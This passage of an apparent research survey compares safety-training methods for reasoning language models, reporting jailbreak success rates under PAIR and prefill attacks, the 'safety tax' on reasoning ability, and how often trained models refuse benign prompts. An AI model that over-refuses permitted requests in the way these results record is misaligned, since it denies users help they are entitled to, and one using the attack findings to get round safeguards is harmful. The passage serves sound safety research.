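Short traces from GPT-4o worked about as well as the improved long ones. Fixed refusals after an empty trace were much less reliable. They barely changed the 7B R1 model's attack success rate and reduced the 32B R1 model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 92.2% to 52.2%.

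Chain-of-Guardrails, which Mao and colleagues designed to prevent self-jailbreak, repairs unsafe reasoning traces instead of taking complete ones from another model. In one version, the original model rewrites the reasoning that overrides its first warning. The other version keeps the faulty reasoning, adds a self-check after it, and trains the model only on the self-check and the answer. When Mao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the faulty reasoning, the success rate of the PAIR attack rose from 26.8% to 59.8%.

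On Qwen3-32B, the rewriting version lowered PAIR's success rate from 80.4% to 17.1%. Average reasoning accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, while fine-tuning on STAR-1 lowered it by almost nine. The model writes the repairs itself, so this result also fits the on-policy explanation. Mao and colleagues trained on 15,000 harmful requests, and their main results do not include an over-refusal rate.

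### R2D and preferences about single steps

Preference optimization usually compares whole responses. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-to-Defend*, apply the idea to individual reasoning steps in a method called R2D. The model first learns to imitate traces from a 70B R1 model, in which a label after each step marks it as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. An additional loss then makes the correct label more likely than its opposite:

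$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(t^{+}) - \log \pi_\theta(t^{-})\big)$$

Here *t*⁺ is the correct label, *t*⁻ the opposite one, and *σ* a function that converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1.

R2D lowered the average success rate of the PAIR attack against six chat models from 52% to 3%, while ordinary safety fine-tuning lowered it to 10%. The attack prompts were written against other models, so they were easier to resist than prompts adapted to the target.

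R2D is less attractive for models that already reason well. Mao and colleagues found that it lowered Qwen3-8B's average attack success rate from 41.7% to 13.5% but reduced its reasoning accuracy by almost 20 percentage points. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning did better than R2D on every safety and reasoning test, for both the 7B R1 model and Qwen3-8B. Neither result is much evidence about preference optimization in general, because R2D's preferences concern only the labels.

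### Reminders during the reasoning

In SafeThink, from Ghosal and colleagues, a guard model scores each reasoning step as the reasoning model writes it. If a step scores below a safety threshold, SafeThink inserts "Wait, think safely" and the reasoning model continues from there.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this on five reasoning models that accept images as well as text. SafeThink reduced the jailbreak success rate from 44.0% to 5.3%, even though a single harmful trace or answer in three attempts counted as a successful jailbreak. Accuracy on visual mathematics problems stayed at about 63.5%, and responses took less than a second longer. Allowing reminders only in the first one to three steps was usually enough.

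The wording of the reminder mattered, because "Wait, think again" did not make the next reasoning steps safe. SafeThink's benefit therefore does not come simply from more thinking.

A reminder can succeed where repeated sampling fails because safe steps are rare without it. In another experiment, Ghosal and colleagues sampled up to 20 possible next steps after a jailbreak and kept the safest, but even that step usually fell below the safety threshold. With the reminder in place, two samples were enough. GRPO also lacks safe samples when every rollout in a group is unsafe. ThinkSafe uses an instruction to produce safe samples during data collection, and after training the model no longer needs the instruction.

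SafeThink has to run a guard model alongside the main one, and anyone who runs an open model can leave SafeThink out. Its main tests also do not measure how often it makes a model refuse benign requests that sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues' one-sentence reminder, which was present for every prompt, more than doubled such refusals. The risk is probably lower with SafeThink, because it intervenes only when the guard model flags a step.

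SafePath trains the model to begin its reasoning trace with a fixed safety reminder, so it needs no guard model during use. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SafePath on the same prompts as ThinkSafe, the model had a safety error of 11.50%, compared with 4.50% for ThinkSafe.

### Whether training on mathematics weakens existing safety

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even if the training data contains nothing harmful. Cho and colleagues examined whether reinforcement learning does the same when the reward depends only on correct mathematics or working code. They tested Qwen2.5 models before and after this training, using 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections.

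After reinforcement learning, the share of harmful responses was 3.2 percentage points lower than before. In two models that had learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning, it was 24.8 points higher.

The comparison is not controlled. Other researchers had built both supervised models, using different training data. Both also started from a 32B chat model, whereas three of the six reinforcement learning models started from versions without chat training, which probably had less safety training to lose. The result supports the claim that this kind of reinforcement learning can leave safety intact, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from the training method.

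Cho and colleagues also prove a limit on how much safety can change:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[s]\big| \le \frac{|\mathrm{Cov}_{p}(s, w)|}{\mathbb{E}_{p}[w]}, \qquad w = e^{g/\beta}$$

Here *s* is the probability that a line of reasoning leads to a safe response and *g* the probability that it leads to a correct one. If the two are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

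The proof treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on a mathematics problem can also change the response to a harmful request. Harmless fine-tuning data can weaken safety in this way, and the theorem does not rule this out.

Ghosal and colleagues, by contrast, blame reinforcement learning for making multimodal models less safe. On one set of image-based jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 69.1% of the time against the reasoning model R1-Onevision and 19.1% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL, the model it came from. But they compared finished models, so another part of the training could be the cause. Jiang and colleagues found that the 70B R1 model was also less safe than the Llama model it came from, though DeepSeek had trained it by supervised fine-tuning alone.

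## What safety gains cost in helpfulness and reasoning ability

Safety training can make a model refuse benign requests or reason less well about the ones it answers. These effects need separate tests, because a model can score as well as before on mathematics and still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process.

In most of the reinforcement learning experiments described so far, the loss of reasoning ability was small. Over-refusal is the bigger problem, and the most popular test for it misses much of it.

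### The safety tax

The idea that making a model safer reduces its ability is older than reasoning models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the term "alignment tax" to Askell et al. (2021). Huang, Hu and colleagues measured the effect in reasoning models in *Safety Tax* (March 2025), which gave it its current name.

They started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from a Qwen chat model, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. One version used DirectRefusal, a dataset in which every response has the same kind of short, fixed trace and then a refusal. The other used long traces from the SafeChain dataset. Reasoning accuracy is the average of AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH500:

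| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.31% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost completely safe on this test, but worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. SafeChain lowered the model's reasoning score by only seven percentage points, but left almost a third of its answers harmful.

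Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but they tested only supervised fine-tuning on responses the model had not written. The size of the loss also varied. Training on SafeChain lowered the 32B R1 model's GPQA score by just one point, possibly because another R1 model had written the traces.

*SAVeR²* turns the idea into a formula:

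$$T = \max\big(0,\ J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big)$$

The safety tax is the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, and it is zero if reasoning improves. The tax was 30.9 points for DirectRefusal and 7.1 points for SafeChain.

Safety training with reinforcement learning still reduces reasoning ability somewhat. *RAPO* reports that Qwen3-8B scored 63.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, before any safety training. It scored 61.6% after plain GRPO, 60.9% after TARS and 60.1% after supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1. These losses are far smaller than the one from DirectRefusal, but reinforcement learning was only slightly better in this comparison than fine-tuning on good examples.

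### Reducing the tax with on-policy self-distillation

ThinkSafe reduces the safety tax by fine-tuning a model on its own safe responses. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that this solves only part of the problem, because the responses come from the original model and stay fixed while the model changes. They add that fine-tuning gives every token equal weight, although the decision to refuse depends mostly on a few early tokens.

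Their method, OPSA, is a version of the on-policy self-distillation that Lee and colleagues compared with GRPO. For a response *y* that the current model has written to a prompt *q*, training reduces the distance from a frozen copy that also receives an instruction *c*:

$$L = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid c, q, y_{<t})\ \|\ p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\big)$$

*c* encourages refusal of harmful prompts and helpful answers to benign ones. Where the two models agree, the loss is close to zero and training changes little. In a test on 500 harmful prompts, the models disagreed most in the first ten tokens of the response, and the disagreement faded after about the thirtieth. This fits Ri and colleagues' finding that the model settles on refusal or compliance early.

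The model can learn from the frozen copy only if the instruction makes that copy safer. Fu and colleagues therefore wrote 30 instructions and measured how often each turned an unsafe response into a safe one. They tried three of these instructions on three models, and the instructions with higher rates always led to safer models after training.

Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with their own version of ThinkSafe on five Qwen3 and R1 models. ThinkSafe lowered the average reasoning score of all five, by 3.5 points on average. OPSA lowered it for three, and the average change across all five was a loss of 0.4 points. Most of the difference came from GPQA and the coding test HumanEval. The two methods were about one point apart in mathematics.

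An average can also hide a drop on one benchmark. Qwen3-8B's overall score rose from 84.0% to 86.6% after OPSA, so the formula shows no tax. But the rise came entirely from coding, while its GPQA score fell from 58.8% to 56.6%.

OPSA was most effective when an attacker supplied the start of the response. Training reduced the success rate of these attacks from 37.3% to 0% on the 1.7B Qwen3 model and from 13.0% to 0% on the 8B model. Against PAIR, which adapts its prompts to the model's replies, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

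### Testing defences on difficult prompts

Ri and colleagues ran the broadest test of over-refusal, applying nine defences to the four open models from their experiments on reasoning traces. They also reused the harmful prompts from those experiments, which were 2,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and the 500 prompts in FORTRESS, written by experts about national security and public safety.

The 2,885 benign prompts come from three sources:

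- OR-Bench-Hard supplies 1,319 safe prompts that are especially likely to provoke refusals.
- FalseReject supplies 1,187 harmless questions that sound toxic.
- CoCoNot supplies 379 acceptable requests that resemble ones a model should decline.

The four guard models that judge the answers are WildGuard, Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and GPT-OSS-Safeguard. The results here use the share of judges that agree instead of a majority vote, so an answer that three of the four classify as a refusal counts as three quarters of a refusal. This makes the results less dependent on any single judge.

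Three of the defences insert safety reminders or checks while the model is thinking, and six change the model through training. Ri and colleagues retrained the six themselves, with the same data and settings for every model. The table gives the attack success rate and then the over-refusal rate for three of the models:

| Defence | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 6.0% | 47.3% / 38.5% | 26.5% / 44.9% |
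| SafePath reminder, no training | 68.2% / 13.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% / 45.5% | 35.8% / 45.3% | 71.7% / 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% / 28.0% | 52.7% / 33.5% | 71.0% / 19.4% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% / 37.8% | 53.5% / 39.2% | 54.6% / 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% / 44.6% | 40.8% / 40.8% | 18.8% / 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% / 35.0% | 55.4% / 53.4% | 44.0% / 67.5% |
| STAIR | 53.8% / 45.3% | 47.5% / 38.8% | 26.4% / 68.6% |

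SafeKey and R1-ACT are forms of supervised fine-tuning. SafeKey adds training on the sentence where a trace turns towards safety, and R1-ACT adds an explicit assessment of harm to each trace.

No defence lowered both the attack success rate and the refusal rate on benign prompts for any of the four models. ThinkSafe had the lowest attack success rate on Qwen3-8B, but it raised the share of benign prompts the model refused from about one in 17 to almost half. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on STAR-1 had the opposite effect and removed much of the caution that OpenAI had trained into the model.

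Ri and colleagues conclude that these defences mostly trade fewer answers to harmful prompts for more refusals of benign ones. That conclusion is too pessimistic for Qwen3-8B. Before training, the model refused 13.1% of the harmful prompts and 6.0% of the benign ones, a difference of 7.1 points. The difference rose to 24.5 points after ThinkSafe and 30.3 after RAPO. Extra refusals at random would have narrowed it, so the trained models were more selective than chance. Some of the improvement could still come from acting on weaker signs of danger that the original model already detected.

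Other results support the pessimistic reading. After STAIR, Qwen3-8B refused 46.2% of the harmful prompts and 45.3% of the benign ones, so its refusals hardly depended on whether a prompt was harmful. After RAPO, GPT-OSS-20B refused benign prompts more often than harmful ones.

### What XSTest misses

Lee and colleagues reported that Qwen3-8B refused only three of XSTest's 250 safe prompts (1.2%) after ThinkSafe. The rate in Ri and colleagues' test was 44.6%, about 37 times as high.

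The two figures come from different copies of the model. Ri and colleagues trained for one pass over the data instead of three, used a different guard model to filter it and changed other settings. Those changes could explain some of the gap, so the gap does not measure the difficulty of the prompts alone.

Fu and colleagues' results allow a cleaner comparison, because they gave the same trained models two tests. One was XSTest and the other was WildBenign, the benign prompts from WildJailbreak. These are the refusal rates before and after their version of ThinkSafe:

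| Model | XSTest | WildBenign |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.2% → 5.1% | 0.2% → 24.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.4% → 1.6% | 0.0% → 7.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% → 1.3% | 0.5% → 14.9% |
| R1 1.5B | 0.8% → 0.8% | 0.5% → 27.0% |
| R1 8B | 0.1% → 1.3% | 0.5% → 14.6% |

Safety training seems to barely lower scores on XSTest, but it lowers them by 8 to 26 percentage points on WildBenign. The untrained models also did well on WildBenign, so its prompts are not inherently difficult. They share the elaborate style of jailbreaks, and safety training appears to have made the models more likely to refuse prompts written that way. XSTest does not detect this because it uses short questions about things like killing a process or shooting a goal.

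XSTest can also rank models wrongly. Without any added defence, Phi-4-Reasoning refused 11.1% of XSTest's safe prompts and GPT-OSS-20B refused 7.9%. On OR-Bench-Hard the order was reversed, with GPT-OSS-20B refusing 58.1% and Phi-4-Reasoning 45.8%.

OR-Bench-Hard consists of prompts chosen because they tend to provoke refusals, so a refusal rate of 44.6% does not mean that a model would refuse almost half of ordinary requests. Language models wrote and filtered the OR-Bench prompts, and a few of these prompts may deserve a refusal. The rates are more useful for comparing a model before and after training than for predicting how often it will refuse users.

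### STAIR and RAPO

Ri and colleagues describe STAIR and RAPO as methods that learn from preferences. This is accurate for STAIR. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, first teach a chat model to reason in labelled steps. The model then explores many possible next steps, as a chess program explores moves, and scores the answers they lead to. Its score combines safety *S* and helpfulness *H*, each between −1 and 1:

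$$R = S \cdot H + 2S$$

A safe, helpful answer with both scores at 1 earns 3, and a safe but useless one (*H* = −1) earns 1. A fully harmful answer earns −3 if it is useful to the attacker and −1 if useless. Because *R* = *S*(*H* + 2) and *H* + 2 is always positive, a safe answer always scores higher than an unsafe one.

The method passes these scores back to the steps that led to each answer, then pairs better and worse steps that follow the same earlier reasoning. Three rounds of direct preference optimization make the better steps more likely.

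On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, STAIR raised a StrongREJECT safety score under attack from 0.41 to 0.88, where 1 is best. The AlpacaEval win rate also rose, from 25.6% to 38.7%, so the model became more helpful on ordinary requests. But Zhang and colleagues used only XSTest's harmful prompts and counted refusals as successes, so that test could not detect over-refusal. Ri and colleagues' results suggest that this omission was serious, although they applied STAIR to reasoning models rather than the chat models used in the original experiments.

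Despite its name, RAPO ("risk-aware preference optimization") uses GRPO with numerical rewards, so Ri and colleagues' comparison did include online reinforcement learning. *RAPO* is based on the idea that a more elaborate jailbreak requires more safety reasoning. In its theoretical model, a prompt hides one harmful idea among *k* harmless ones, and the number of safety judgements needed for a refusal grows in proportion to *k*.

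The experimental evidence that safety reasoning causes refusals is correlational. When Qwen3-1.7B refused attacks from SORRY-Bench, safety reasoning made up 27.9% of its traces, compared with 15.7% when it complied. A model that was already going to refuse would also write more about safety, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the refusals.

RAPO first fine-tunes the model to open every trace with a paragraph of safety reasoning. During reinforcement learning, a judge rates the prompt's complexity and scores the paragraph 1 if it suits the prompt, 0 if it is too brief or too long, and −1 if it contains no safety reasoning. The answer adds 1 to the reward if it refuses a harmful prompt or helps with a benign one, and subtracts 1 otherwise.

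This reward also applies to benign prompts, which could make the model needlessly suspicious. On these prompts, a refusal after well-judged safety reasoning receives the same total reward (1 − 1 = 0) as a helpful answer without any safety reasoning (−1 + 1 = 0).

In the original experiments, RAPO lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 62.3% to 7.4%, and refusals on XSTest rose from 0.8% to 9.6%. Ri and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning stage for three passes instead of ten, which may have weakened RAPO. They also had to adapt it to the trace formats of Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, the two models on which it did worst.

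### Reinforcement learning methods outside the comparison

The comparison did not include TARS, RECAP or Beacon. Kim and colleagues report that TARS balances safety and refusals better than other training methods. Peng and colleagues report less over-refusal with RECAP, and Chen and colleagues report that Beacon made Qwen3-8B much safer with almost no increase in refusals. All three groups relied heavily on XSTest, so their results support reinforcement learning only if they hold on harder benign prompts.

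In the SARA paper's experiments, training an 8B R1 model with RECAP made its answers much safer, and the model still answered about as many of OR-Bench's benign prompts as before. This is a clear case of reinforcement learning improving safety without more refusals on difficult prompts, but it is only one model, and it already refused about a third of the benign prompts before training.

TARS did less well when other researchers trained it. In the *RAPO* comparison, it raised Qwen3-8B's refusals on XSTest from 0.8% to 8.0%, while plain GRPO raised them to 4.8%. Jailbreaks from WildJailbreak still succeeded 35.3% of the time after TARS. Liu and colleagues also found more over-refusal after TARS, using a different model and different prompts. Kim and colleagues trained TARS on the easier part of OR-Bench, which might help it on the harder part.

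Beacon's reported over-refusal rates come from XSTest. Beacon trains on safe examples from ThinkSafe, and XSTest largely failed to detect ThinkSafe's over-refusal. Beacon's KL penalty on benign prompts may prevent the same problem, but a harder test would be a better way to check. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that Beacon relies on existing reward models and safety evaluators, so a judge that is too lenient towards needless refusals would affect both training and testing.

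Over-refusal also appears in much larger models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, describes reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmless, borderline and harmful tasks. Compared with the supervised model, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, and compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. A later training stage, MOPD, lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the stage before, the final model refused 3.5% more harmful requests than the supervised model and complied with 1.6% fewer harmless ones.

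Larger models seem to over-refuse less after safety training. In an earlier version of Beam, increasing the safety-trained model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and method, lowered over-refusal by a relative 48.7%. Ri and colleagues tested much smaller models, so their results may overstate the drawbacks of safety training for the largest ones.

### How scores can hide the cost

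The choice of judge can change both the size of a measured safety gain and which behaviour counts towards it. Before safety training, Qwen3-8B's failure rate on WildJailbreak was 38.35% with Llama-Guard-3, 62.3% with the HarmBench judge and 85.7% under Ri and colleagues' rule. *RAPO* gave the HarmBench judge the reasoning trace as well as the answer, while Ri and colleagues counted every answer that was not a refusal as a failure.

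Under that last rule, a defence can improve its score only by refusing more, which puts methods such as safe-completion training at a disadvantage. Defences that score well are also more likely to refuse harmless requests more often. A judge of harmful content would give credit for a harmless redirection, but it would score a useless reply the same way.

On benign prompts, a judge that checks only for refusals misses vague answers that avoid the question, even though they do not help the user. The loss of helpfulness can therefore be greater than the over-refusal rate.

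If a study counts refusals as safe responses but does not measure how often the model refuses benign prompts, its results cannot show how much helpfulness the model lost by refusing them. The study that introduced STAIR has this limitation.

Averaging harm and over-refusal together can hide a cost that a study has measured. The four-test safety error reported for ThinkSafe and Beacon can do this, as Lee and colleagues' results for Qwen3-0.6B after training on DirectRefusal show:

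| Measure (lower is better) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful | 68.44% | 43.85% |
| StrongREJECT, harmful | 66.45% | 11.82% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 52.80% | 36.30% |
| XSTest, refused | 5.20% | 83.60% |
| Average of all four | 48.22% | 43.89% |

The model's average score improved by more than four points, even though the model now refused five out of six safe prompts. Three of the four tests measure harm, so a one-point drop in each harm rate offsets a three-point rise in over-refusal. If harm and over-refusal each made up half of the score, it would have worsened from 33.9% to 57.1%.

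Two of the five tests in Fu and colleagues' safety score measure over-refusal, so the score penalises it, but a model that refuses more harmless prompts can still score higher. On Qwen3-1.7B, OPSA scored 92.9 out of 100 and ThinkSafe 89.9, yet the OPSA model refused 20.8% of WildBenign's prompts, compared with 7.6% for ThinkSafe and none before training. Whether OPSA's higher score is an improvement depends on how often the model's users send harmful requests and how much damage a harmful answer would do, and a fixed average can't reflect either.
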